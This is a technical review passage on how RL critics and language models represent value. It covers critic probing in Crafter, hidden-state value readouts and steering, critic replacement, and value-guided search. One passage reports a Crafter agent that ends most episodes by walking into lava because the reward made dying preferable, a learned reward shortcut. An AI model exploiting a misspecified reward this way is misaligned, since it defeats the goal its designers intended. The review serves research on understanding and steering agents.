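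In Crafter, an agent can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. A critic that had learned this rule would give its highest estimate when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present, while one that merely associated diamonds with reward would raise its estimate whenever a diamond was in view. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 situations just before the agent mined its first diamond and created versions without the diamond, without the pickaxe, and without either. They left out situations in which the agent could have made a new pickaxe immediately.

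| What the critic's estimates should show | Situations tested | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| Highest with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Highest with both iron and a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Higher for a ripe plant than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Visible water adds most when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Visible cows add most when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% |

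Random estimates would pass the tests with diamonds and iron only a quarter of the time. The critic combines information about the surroundings with information about what the agent is carrying.

Naderi and colleagues' tests show that the critic has learned which combinations lead to reward, but not that it could predict what the world will look like a few steps later. Their conclusion that the critic contains an implicit world model is therefore a strong description of what they found. The tests also require experimenters to know the rules and decide the right ordering in advance, so it would be harder to know what to test in a less familiar environment.

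The agent's value estimates start high and fall as it collects tools and materials. When the experimenters swapped the inventories from an early and a late moment of the same episode, the estimate at both moments was lower with the later inventory in 89% of 10,000 episodes. Each achievement is rewarded only once, and the agent has no memory of what it has already done, so a full inventory is a sign that most of the rewards are gone. A reader who mistook value for preference could easily conclude that the agent dislikes having tools.

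The critic's estimates also help to explain why the agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava. By then it had usually completed most achievements, and it was nearly always short of food, water or energy. If it stayed alive, it would lose health, with a penalty of 0.1 per point. Regaining a point ten steps later would return only 0.09 after discounting, and dying in lava carried no penalty. In 72% of cases, the critic's estimate just before the agent entered the lava was negative, so by that estimate dying immediately was better than continuing. Another agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, did not kill itself this way, and it found more diamonds and ate more plants.

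This is some evidence that the actor and critic agreed, since the training reward made lava attractive and both had apparently learned this. However, in the other 28% of cases, the agent walked into the lava although its critic did not predict a loss from staying alive. The 72% would also be more informative if compared with how often the critic's estimates were negative in similar situations where the agent stayed out of the lava. Finally, the main results come from a single training run, so another agent might have learned different shortcuts.

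The diamond tests and the CoinRun test used much the same method, but the Crafter critic responded to diamonds, while the CoinRun critic did not respond to the coin. The difference probably comes from the training data. Crafter generates a new map for every episode, and the agent had encountered diamonds both with and without the pickaxe needed to collect them. In CoinRun, the coin and the wall always appeared together, so the critic could predict the reward without distinguishing them.

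Naderi and colleagues tested only the critic in this way. An experimenter could show the actor the same altered situations and measure whether adding a diamond makes the actor more likely to walk towards it, and whether that effect depends on the pickaxe. If the critic's estimate rose but the actor's choices stayed the same, the diamond would be part of the critic's prediction but not the agent's goal.

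## Value estimates inside language models

A language model trained without a critic may still form value estimates inside its policy network, because estimating how likely each option is to succeed makes it easier to choose a good next step. These estimates might be located in a particular part of the network. Researchers look for them with a **value readout**, a small model trained to predict value from the network's internal activity.

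### Training a value readout

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. This list is the **hidden state**, and each number in it is a coordinate. To build a readout, researchers record hidden states from many partly finished tasks, estimate how well the model does from each of those points, and fit a function that predicts the second from the first. The simplest is a weighted sum:

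V̂ = w · h + b

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* holds one weight for each coordinate of *h*, and *b* is a constant. The researchers fit *w* and *b* while keeping the language model fixed.

The training target can be the model's success rate over repeated runs from the same point, the reward from a single run, or the next estimate, as in temporal-difference learning. According to *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the readout's output can be treated as the true value under the model's policy only if the hidden state retains everything in the text so far that bears on the outcome.

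A readout can be perfectly accurate without detecting what it seems to detect. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes readouts that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy at one layer of a language model, but the differences in the hidden states came entirely from the format of the tasks. The model reasoned the same way in all three cases, and experiments that altered its hidden states found no link to its reasoning. A value readout could similarly rely on something as simple as question length.

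### Decoding information and changing behaviour

A model can also hold correct information that it fails to use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a readout to find the right answer in a model's final hidden state on trials where the model had answered wrongly. The readout succeeded 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing. Information may also affect behaviour in a form that the chosen readout cannot decode.

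To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the behaviour changes. But pushing the hidden state along *w*, the readout's direction, may not change the behaviour even if the model uses the information. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, where the first is the value plus some unrelated quantity and the second is the unrelated quantity alone. The best readout subtracts the second from the first, so *w* is (1, −1). If the policy depends on the sum of the two coordinates, moving along *w* doesn't affect it, because the sum stays the same.

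| Change to the hidden state | Effect on the readout | Effect on the policy's input |
|---|---|---|
| The value really rises by 1: (+1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Edit along the readout's direction: (+0.5, −0.5) | +1 | 0 |

The policy responds to value in this example, but the edit along *w* does not change the policy. The readout needs the second coordinate to cancel noise, and the edit changes that coordinate in a way that a real change in value never would.

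Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the same kind of gap in three language models. They constructed a series of directions, ranging from one suited to detecting a concept to the difference between the average hidden states with and without it. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally, so that no direction would score better just by disrupting the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for changing behaviour was at least as close to the difference between averages as the best direction for detection was.

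The success of a line of reasoning is closer to value than truthfulness or sentiment is. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with three million parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles by searching and backtracking. They could decode from its hidden states whether the reasoning was on track, but none of the directions they found consistently improved the reasoning when they pushed the hidden states along it.

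### A few coordinates that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, claim to have located an evaluative part of language models. They trained a two-layer network to estimate value from a model's hidden state, using temporal-difference learning on the model's answers to mathematics problems and other tasks. They then ranked the coordinates of the hidden state by the total size of the network's weights on them, and removed the lowest-ranked ones from its input. The network predicted success about as well with fewer than 1% of the coordinates as with all of them. They call the remaining coordinates "value neurons".

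The readout predicted only modestly well, partly because it had to predict before the model began its answer. Its performance can be measured as the chance that it gives a higher score to a question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across four models and two tests, the readout averaged 0.67 when Xu and colleagues kept the best-performing number of coordinates. Question length alone gave 0.62 and did better than the readout for the smallest model. A few coordinates may therefore be enough because little can be predicted at that point beyond how hard the question looks. When the readout used the hidden state at the end of the answer, its result was mostly above 0.8.

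Xu and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these coordinates by setting the top 1% to zero in each of four early layers, one layer at a time, and running the model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems. For comparison, they also set the same number of other coordinates to zero.

| Coordinates removed | Average accuracy over four layers | Lowest accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
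| None | 75.2% | – |
| Value neurons | 20.3% | 1.2% |
| Random | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| Chosen by a readout trained on next-token prediction | 76.4% | 75.2% |
| Chosen by the size of the model's weights | 71.6% | 61.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a method for finding a network's important parts | 65.8% | 48.2% |

Removing the value neurons in one layer also reduced accuracy on mathematics much more than on factual recall. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 93.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy on one test of factual recall rose by 3.6 points, and on another it fell by 3.0. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that these neurons are specifically related to reward.

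Answer length could also explain the difference. If the removal caused a fatal error at 0.2% of tokens, it would ruin 45% of 300-token answers but only 1% of five-token answers. The fall to 1.2% in one layer also looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a critic, because a model with no estimate of its chances could still do arithmetic. Better evidence would be a specific failure of evaluation, such as a model that calculates correctly but no longer abandons hopeless approaches.

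Xu and colleagues call their removal experiments preliminary and name two confounds. A readout trained on a different set of answers might select different coordinates. The selected coordinates may also overlap with those that have unusually large activations, which can be important to a network whatever they represent. They also removed four groups of coordinates that earlier research had linked to extreme activations or weights. The most damaging of these removals cut MATH500 accuracy to 65.8%, while removing the value neurons in the same layer cut it to 37.0%. This makes large activations a less likely explanation, but a partial overlap is still possible.

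Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created the value neurons. Xu and colleagues looked for them in a base model and in two models that other developers had trained from it with reinforcement learning. About 45% of the base model's top 1% of neurons were also in the top 1% of each trained model, compared with the 1% expected by chance. This overlap does not resolve the confound, because coordinates with large activations could also persist through further training.

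The same paper describes "dopamine neurons", which track changes in value. Xu and colleagues split answers into paragraphs and estimated the value at each break by having the model finish the answer several times. The change from one break to the next is a reward prediction error, the quantity that dopamine is thought to signal in the brain. They trained a second readout to predict this change, leaving out changes smaller than 0.3, and again found that a few coordinates were enough. In their examples, one coordinate peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. However, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged only 0.28 across all layers of one model.

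Even a weak signal can help choose between drafts. In one experiment, three models wrote four versions of each next paragraph and continued with the one that the best layer's readout scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the version was picked at random.

The dopamine bursts in Steinberg's rats caused learning, but nothing similar can happen here, because the model's weights stay fixed while it writes. Xu and colleagues say the name is only an analogy. A language model can still learn from examples in its prompt. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied this by giving Llama 3 70B the results of earlier rounds of a game in which it made two choices in a row and received a reward only after the second.

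Demircan and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into separate features, to Llama and found one feature that correlated with the error of a Q-learning model (a correlation of 0.58). When they switched it off, Llama played worse and less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not make its play less like a Q-learner's. This is better evidence than Xu's removals that a model uses the signals found in it, because the researchers had predicted which kind of learning would suffer. The game was very simple, though, with just two choices and fixed rewards.

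### A policy that supplies its own baseline

Value readouts can be useful in training even if the model doesn't use the information itself. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces PPO's critic with a linear readout of the policy's own hidden states. The method, POISE, predicts how often the current policy answers a given question correctly and uses the prediction as the baseline. The readout's inputs are the average hidden state near the end of the question, the average near the end of the model's reasoning, and a measure of how uncertain the model was about each token. The policy has already computed all of these, so the readout adds almost no computation.

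A baseline must not depend on the action, but this readout uses information from the answer itself. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time. The correct baseline is 0.5, so a correct answer should have an advantage of +0.5. If a correct answer's hidden states indicate that it is probably correct, the readout might predict 0.9, which leaves an advantage of only +0.1. A correct answer for which the readout predicts 0.1 would have an advantage of +0.9. Training would then favour correct answers that the readout rates as probably wrong.

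POISE avoids this by having the policy write two answers to every question. The readout learns to predict each answer's reward from the hidden states of the other answer, and this prediction serves as the baseline. The policy writes the two answers independently, so the baseline does not bias the update. The readout keeps learning as the policy changes.

Choi and colleagues compared POISE with PPO and with reduced versions of their own method by training a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

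| Method | Answers per question | Average score on seven mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 25.8% |
| POISE | 2 | 50.1% |
| PPO with a critic as large as the policy | 1 | 49.3% |
| POISE with the question's hidden states only | 1 | 47.5% |
| POISE with each answer supplying its own baseline | 1 | 40.7% |

The lead over PPO is small and may depend on the quality of the PPO critic. More importantly, a linear readout that needs little compute did about as well as a second network the size of the policy. The drop to 40.7% suggests that the bias from using an answer's own hidden states hurts performance.

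POISE also did better than DAPO, a variant of GRPO, when Choi and colleagues trained two models on six kinds of task. Averaged over 17 tests, POISE scored 58.1% and DAPO 56.8% with one model, and 49.9% and 48.0% with the other. DAPO used eight answers per question, so a batch of the same size covered a quarter as many questions as with POISE, which makes updates noisier. To separate this effect from the readout's contribution, the researchers tested a method that uses two answers per question, with the reward of one as the baseline for the other. POISE beat it by 1.7 and 1.6 points.

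These results show that the policy's hidden states contain information about its chances of success, and that a readout can track those chances as the policy improves. They don't show that the policy uses this information when it generates text. The readout gives one number per question, which mostly reflects how hard the question is for the model and doesn't compare possible next steps. Like any baseline, it affects the policy only through training.

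### Correct rankings and wrong moves

To guide behaviour, an evaluative part would have to distinguish between the available actions. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for value estimates that do this in three language models acting as agents. In the Grid task, the agent had to reach a goal on a five-by-five map with hidden obstacles. It could see only the four neighbouring squares, but its prompt listed everything it had seen so far. The models succeeded on 13% to 58% of the maps and often moved back and forth between the same squares.

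The researchers defined the value of a move by the length of the shortest path remaining after it, treating unseen squares as free. They trained a linear readout to predict the values of all four moves from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They also used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 for buying a product that matches an instruction. They defined the value of clicking on a product as the average reward over 40 continuations by the same model, and the readout only had to predict which of two products had the higher value.

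| Model | Grid: only the readout correct | Grid: only the policy correct | WebShop: only the readout correct | WebShop: only the policy correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

Luo and colleagues call this *value-policy dissociation*. It resembles what happened when the CoinRun agent ran past the place its critic rated highest, except that here the value estimates and the choices come from the same network.

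The comparison is uneven, however, because the researchers trained the readout on 1,200 maps labelled with the correct distances but did not train the policy on the task. The hidden state contains a nearly complete copy of the known map. A readout with thousands of weights for each move might compute the ranking from simpler facts, such as an obstacle to the east and a goal to the north, even if the model never evaluated the moves. Luo and colleagues showed that the readout still ranks moves well where an obstacle forces a detour, so it does more than measure the straight route to the goal. A further control would be to train the same kind of readout to predict distances to a square that plays no part in the task. If that readout did equally well, the hidden state would contain a good map but not necessarily an evaluation of the moves.

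### From a readout to a change of choice

Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models act on the readout's ranking. They compared edits along the readout's direction with *Natural Value Transport*, a transformation learned from how hidden states change when values change.

1. Take a prompt in which the agent has just discovered an obstacle, and write a second version in which the same square is free. Keep the pair if the obstacle changes the shortest path for at least one other possible move.
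2. Run the model on both prompts. Record the difference between the hidden states, Δh, and the difference between the readout's estimates for the four moves, Δv.
3. Over many such pairs, fit a matrix B so that BΔv is as close as possible to Δh. The matrix converts a change in values into the change in the hidden state that usually accompanies it.
4. When the agent has to move, compare its preferred move with the one the readout ranks highest. If they differ, specify a change δv that makes the agent's move look worse and the readout's move look better.
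5. Add αBδv to the hidden state, where α sets the strength of the edit, and let the model choose.

In WebShop, each pair in the first step consists of two products on the same page. The fitted matrix then has a single column, close to an average difference between the hidden states for better and worse products. It therefore resembles the plain difference that Sadeghi and Becker found better for changing behaviour.

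Edits along the readout's direction had little effect on choices when they were just large enough to produce the desired change in the readout. This comparison favours the learned transformation, because its edits are larger. When the researchers matched the sizes of the two kinds of edit, those along the readout's direction shifted choices at some layers, but not consistently across tasks. The learned transformation shifted choices more reliably, mainly in later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor scrambled versions of the transformation reproduced this pattern.

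Luo and colleagues next let the readout and the transformation guide whole episodes.

| Task | Model | Episodes | Result without edits | Result with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, success rate | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Grid, success rate | GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Grid, success rate | Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| WebShop, average reward | Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 |
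| WebShop, average reward | GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, average reward | Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 |

All six results improved, though a gain of six successes in 100 could easily be luck. The model that improved most in WebShop was also the one whose choices the edits changed most often, in 55% of the decisions tested.

These gains show that the edits can steer the model toward products the readout rates highly, but not that the model had evaluated the products itself and ignored the result. The readout had learned from thousands of simulated purchases which products lead to reward, and a separate program with the same knowledge could have guided the edits equally well. Changes resembling natural ones affect the model's choices while scrambled ones do not, which is stronger evidence that the model's own processing involves value. This evidence is incomplete in the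 Grid task, because turning a free square into an obstacle changes the model's map as well as the values, and the transformation may capture both.

### Predicted success and pursued goals

The value readouts of Xu, Choi and Luo all predict success on a task that researchers defined, such as giving a correct answer or reaching a marked square. A network can contain this information without pursuing that success, just as a chess player who is trying to lose still needs to know which moves are strong.

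One alternative is to train the readout on the model's own choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered two models thousands of pairs of tasks, recorded which task each model carried out, and turned these choices into a score for each task. They then trained a linear readout to predict the score from the hidden state. Its predictions for new tasks correlated with the actual scores at 0.87 and 0.94.

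Gilg and colleagues then tested whether the readout followed changes in preference. It normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt told one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, to play an evil character. The order did not reverse for a similar readout built on a separate text-processing model, which only had information about the content of the conversation. They also added the readout's direction to the hidden states for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they shifted this intervention from strongly against a task to strongly in its favour, the probability that Gemma chose the task rose from about 1% to 99%. Random directions had no effect.

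Unlike in Luo's experiments, the readout's own direction controlled the model's choices here. This may be because Gilg and colleagues trained the readout to predict choices, so it could have found the policy's preferences instead of an evaluation that those preferences depend on. In an actor-critic, these are different quantities. But the readout may reflect something broader than a preference between tasks, because it also scored true and false statements differently when the model had nothing to choose.

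Another approach is to start with reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes models trained in a maze designed to have no prior associations with good or bad. The researchers extracted one direction for rewarded runs and another for punished runs. Pushing a model along the punishment direction led it to describe itself negatively in tasks unrelated to the maze. They conclude that reinforcement learning draws on an existing estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Such an estimate might show that a model is making progress towards a goal without identifying the goal.

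To identify the goal, researchers would need situations in which different goals require different actions. The earlier maze agent, for example, learned to run to the upper right corner instead of to the cheese. Researchers could move the cheese, then train one readout to predict the distance to the cheese and another to predict the distance to the corner. Both might be accurate, since the agent has to keep track of its surroundings whatever it is trying to reach. The researchers could then alter the hidden state the way a real change in each distance would, testing each distance separately. If only the changes to the corner estimate affected the agent's route, that would be evidence that it pursues the corner.

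The evidence would be stronger if the edited agent kept heading for the new target over many steps and around unfamiliar obstacles, without anyone refitting the readout. Removing the estimate should also stop the agent from seeking the corner but leave it able to navigate elsewhere when instructed. Luo and colleagues tested edits over whole episodes, but with only one candidate goal in each task.

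The result might still hold only in some contexts. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma along the same direction during open-ended conversations, the evil character became more evil, but the model's default character did not become measurably more evil. A direction that influences choices can therefore favour different outcomes depending on the prompt, so a developer who found it would still not know what the model would pursue in every situation.

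## What happens when the value estimate is replaced

Replacing an agent's critic, for instance with one trained on another reward, is a more drastic intervention than steering a language model's hidden state while it runs. The new critic can affect behaviour only if training continues or if the agent uses value estimates to choose actions. A PPO agent stops using its critic once training ends, so replacing the critic then would not change its behaviour.

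### When training continues

Suppose a learner in state s₀ can go left to s₁, which leads to a reward of 1, or right to s₂, which leads to no reward. There is no discounting. An engineer installs a critic that estimates V(s₁) = 0 and V(s₂) = 2, so it ranks the two states in the wrong order.

The actor's response depends on λ, which sets how much its advantages rely on actual rewards and how much on the critic's intermediate estimates. At λ = 1, the advantage is the actual return minus V(s₀), which is 1 − V(s₀) for left and 0 − V(s₀) for right. The wrong estimates for s₁ and s₂ have dropped out, and V(s₀) is only a baseline, so the expected update is the same as before the swap. At λ = 0, the advantages are 0 − V(s₀) for left and 2 − V(s₀) for right, so the actor learns to go right, where there is no reward. For any λ, the advantage of left exceeds that of right by

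(1 − λ)(V(s₁) − V(s₂)) + λ(1 − 0) = 3λ − 2

The actor therefore moves towards the reward from the start if λ is above two thirds. At 0.95, a common setting, the difference is 0.85, close to the correct value of 1. (This describes the plain policy gradient. Many PPO programs also rescale advantages in every batch, so a badly wrong critic can change the size of the average step even at λ = 1.)

The critic also keeps learning. With a step size of 0.5, each visit to a state moves that state's estimated value halfway to the reward that follows. The table assumes λ = 0 and a learner that goes left once and right once in every round. The last column is the running total, across rounds, of the advantage of left minus the advantage of right.

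| Rounds | V(s₁) | V(s₂) | Total push towards left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.25 | −2.25 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.13 | −1.63 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.06 | −0.81 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.03 | +0.09 |

The critic ranks the states correctly again after two rounds, but the actor takes six rounds to make up for what it learned from the wrong estimates.

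Recovery also requires the learner to keep trying both actions. If it stops going left, V(s₁) stays at 0. V(s₂) falls towards 0 with every visit but never drops below it, so the wrong order persists even though the critic is still learning.

### Critics that began as reward models

Language model developers have run into this problem by accident. They often start PPO's critic as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score complete answers. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained this way on competition mathematics soon wrote much shorter answers and solved fewer problems.

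A reward model tends to give unfinished text a low score. When it serves as the critic, its estimate rises as the answer grows, and each rise counts as a positive prediction error. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.01 with every token. At λ = 0.95, a token then has an advantage of about 0.20 if 100 more tokens follow it and 0.08 if ten more do, however good the answer is. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to this bias in favour of early tokens.

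In the example with s₁ and s₂, the critic recovered within two rounds because the reward came one step later. Recovery is slower with long answers, because a critic that also trains with λ = 0.95 learns almost entirely from its own earlier estimates, as *VAPO* (2025) points out.

Yuan and colleagues trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy before the actor began to learn, and they set λ to 1 for the critic's training targets while leaving it at 0.95 for the actor. With these two changes, the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO*, also from ByteDance, keeps both changes and adds several others, including a λ that rises with the length of the answer. It scored 60.4 on the 2024 competition.

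Yuan and colleagues also argue that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the actor's update. That holds in general only at λ = 1, and the collapse they describe at λ = 0.95 is a counterexample.

### A critic that cannot relearn

If the engineer freezes the swapped critic, its errors are never corrected. At λ = 0, the advantage of right exceeds that of left by 2 in every round, so the actor's preference for right keeps growing no matter how often it goes there and receives no reward. The frozen critic in effect acts as a reward for entering s₂. At λ = 0.95, the actor still learns to go left, because most of its training signal comes from the real reward.

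In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately freeze the critic while training the policy. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), first trains a value model on scored answers from several language models to predict, at each token, how good the finished answer will be. The value model's input includes a sample of the policy's answers to other questions, so that its predictions can account for that policy's abilities. DVPO then uses the frozen model to compute the advantages for a PPO-style update.

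The table gives scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests on which a language model judges the answers.

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 10.4 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 10.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 12.6 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 20.6 | 36.3 | 34.1 | 39.2 |

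DVPO was ahead in every case, but in one it beat PPO by only 0.1 points. Huang and colleagues also report that it used 30% to 40% less memory and 30% to 45% less training time. With the Llama model, the frozen value model was 68.1% accurate on held-out preference data, compared with 60.6% for PPO's critic at the end of training. On requests from another dataset, the accuracies were 63.3% and 57.5%.

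Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary training from human feedback gains nothing from learning a critic during training. The reward model is already fixed, so a critic that learns from it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the original data did. This is right about preferences, but the value of a half-finished answer also depends on the policy that will finish it. The formal argument assumes that the frozen value model stays accurate for the current policy, which is the point in doubt. They concede that fixed guidance may fail if the policy changes a lot, and that a frozen model can't make full use of new feedback.

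In DVPO, the policy receives reward during training only through the value model, and nothing else in the procedure would correct the policy if that model were different. Huang and colleagues did not test this, but if they had trained the value model on the preferences of people who wanted terse answers, the same procedure should have produced a policy that gives terse answers.

### Values consulted during search

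An agent that consults its value estimates when it acts can respond to new ones without further training. One example is Lc0, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. The value output of its network gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Since version 0.30.0, users can adjust these chances to suit the opponent's strength (Lc0, 2023).

Suppose the network gives a quiet position a 10% chance of a win and a 10% chance of a loss, and a sharp position a 40% chance of each. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, both positions are worth 0. Against a weaker opponent, the adjusted chances of a win and a loss might be 20% and 5% for the quiet position and 60% and 20% for the sharp one. Their values are then 0.15 and 0.4, so the search favors the sharp position.

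The adjustment doesn't change the policy output, and Lc0 advises users to let the search examine at least 10,000 positions for the intended effect. The reason lies in how an AlphaZero-style search divides its visits. It chooses the move with the highest sum of the average value found so far and a bonus:

c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the policy's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to this move, N is the number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B 0.1, but the adjusted values are 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. With c = 1.5, the visits divide roughly as follows.

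| Total visits | Visits to A, which the policy favours | Visits to B, which the new values favour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 | 57 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 670 | 9,330 |

The program plays the most visited move, so a short search follows the old policy and a long one follows the new values.

The Lc0 project used the adjustment for a program that plays without one of its knights to give opponents a head start. The project reported 178 wins, two draws and no losses in about 180 very fast games on the website Lichess, against people with an average rating of 2560. The program played well with altered estimates, but without a comparison to the unadjusted values, the games don't show how much the alteration helped. Strengthening the adjustment makes the program more aggressive, and eventually it overreaches.

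### Values that guide writing

A value model can guide a language model in a similar way. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote solutions to competition problems in blocks of 4,096 tokens. For each partial solution it kept, the search generated two possible next blocks and continued with the one that a separate value model scored higher. The search then chose the final answer by a vote across the finished solutions, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

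Wang and colleagues had trained the value model to predict how often this generator would reach a correct answer. They then replaced the value model with other scoring models and left the generator unchanged. The table gives average accuracy on four competitions, with 256 solutions per problem.

| Scoring model | Scores used only in the final vote | Scores also used during the search |
|---|---|---|
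| Value model trained for this generator | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Reward model trained to compare answers, on the same data | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd, which scores each step | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which scores each step | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| None (each solution has one vote) | 39.7% | – |

Replacing the value model immediately lowered performance by 3.4 to 5.5 points, with no change to the generator's weights. All four scoring models are meant to favor correct mathematics, so the differences reflect how well each one predicts success with this generator, not different goals. A scorer designed for another goal, such as brevity, would also change which blocks survive, but it could only select from what the generator writes. If the generator produces a certain kind of solution once in a thousand attempts, 256 attempts will include at least one only 23% of the time.

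The value model also guided larger generators. With a generator of seven billion parameters, the search scored 56.4%, compared with 50.5% for an unweighted vote. With 14 billion, it scored 61.0% against 59.6%, and on one of the four competitions it scored lower than the vote, 59.6% against 67.0%. This is possibly because the value model still estimated the small generator's chances of success, so the search may have discarded partial solutions that only the larger generator could finish. The larger generator also had a smaller budget of 64 solutions, so the cause is uncertain.

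### How optimisation finds the errors

A policy or a search that selects high estimates also, in effect, selects overestimates. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and the critic's error on each is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average estimate for an option picked at random is 0, which is correct. But the highest of the ten estimates is +1 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Searching more options therefore makes it more likely that the chosen one is worth less than its estimate.

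Ordinary trial and error can correct this, because an agent that goes to an overrated state finds out what is there. A search can interfere with the correction. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied TD-MPC2, a program that controls simulated robots by planning a few steps ahead in a learned model and adding a value estimate for what follows. The planner collects the training data, but the value function estimates the returns of a separate learned policy. The estimates were on average 15% too high for a simple hopping robot, 231% for a trotting dog and 2,159% for a running humanoid.

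Lin and colleagues explain the problem with a small map that has two end points, one of which is overrated. Starting on the left, a planner that looks one step ahead sees a reward of 10 and always takes it, so it avoids the overrated end but never corrects its value estimate. If the planner later starts on the right, the false estimate leads it to the worse end. An agent that followed the highest value estimate would have gone to the overrated end early on and learned from the mistake.

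Their remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the actions in the planner's data, so that the value function does not have to estimate the value of untried actions. This improved performance on the difficult tasks. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes errors in the other direction. On a simulated running dog, TD-MPC2 trained without its planner gave nearly the same low value to every episode. When trained with the planner, it made much smaller errors, probably because the planner's many random trials included better outcomes. Planning can therefore improve value estimates by adding good actions to the training data, but it can also make them worse because it leaves out bad actions.

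These errors arose when a value function and the behaviour around it had developed together. A replacement critic from another agent is likely to make larger errors, because it learned from the situations that agent encountered. Freezing the critic removes the usual correction, so the actor can keep moving towards whatever the critic overrates.

### Exchanging reward weights

Designers can avoid replacing the whole value function by storing its parts separately. *Successor features* split a value into what will happen and how much each outcome is worth. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) traces this method to work by Peter Dayan in 1993, which André Barreto and colleagues extended in 2017.

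The designer first chooses a list of features φ, such as food and water. The successor features ψ are the discounted amounts of each feature that the agent can expect after an action:

ψ(s, a) = E[φₜ₊₁ + γφₜ₊₂ + γ²φₜ₊₃ + … | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = w · φ, then Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a). The agent learns ψ in the same way as a value function, with one prediction error per feature. To change what the agent pursues, an engineer changes w and leaves ψ alone.

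Suppose the T-maze has food at the east exit and water at the west exit. With γ = 0.9, the successor features at the junction are as follows.

| Turn | Food | Water | Q with weights (1, 0) | Q with weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| West | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

When the weights change from food to water, the agent turns west on its next run, without having to learn the maze again.

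But ψ also depends on what the agent does later, so the agent can choose badly even when the new weights are correct. Suppose a side door at the foot of the maze leads to a sip of water worth 0.5, and the agent learned its successor features while turning east nine times in ten. With the new weights, it estimates that walking on to the junction is worth only 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081, so it takes the side door. Walking on and turning west would have earned it 0.81.

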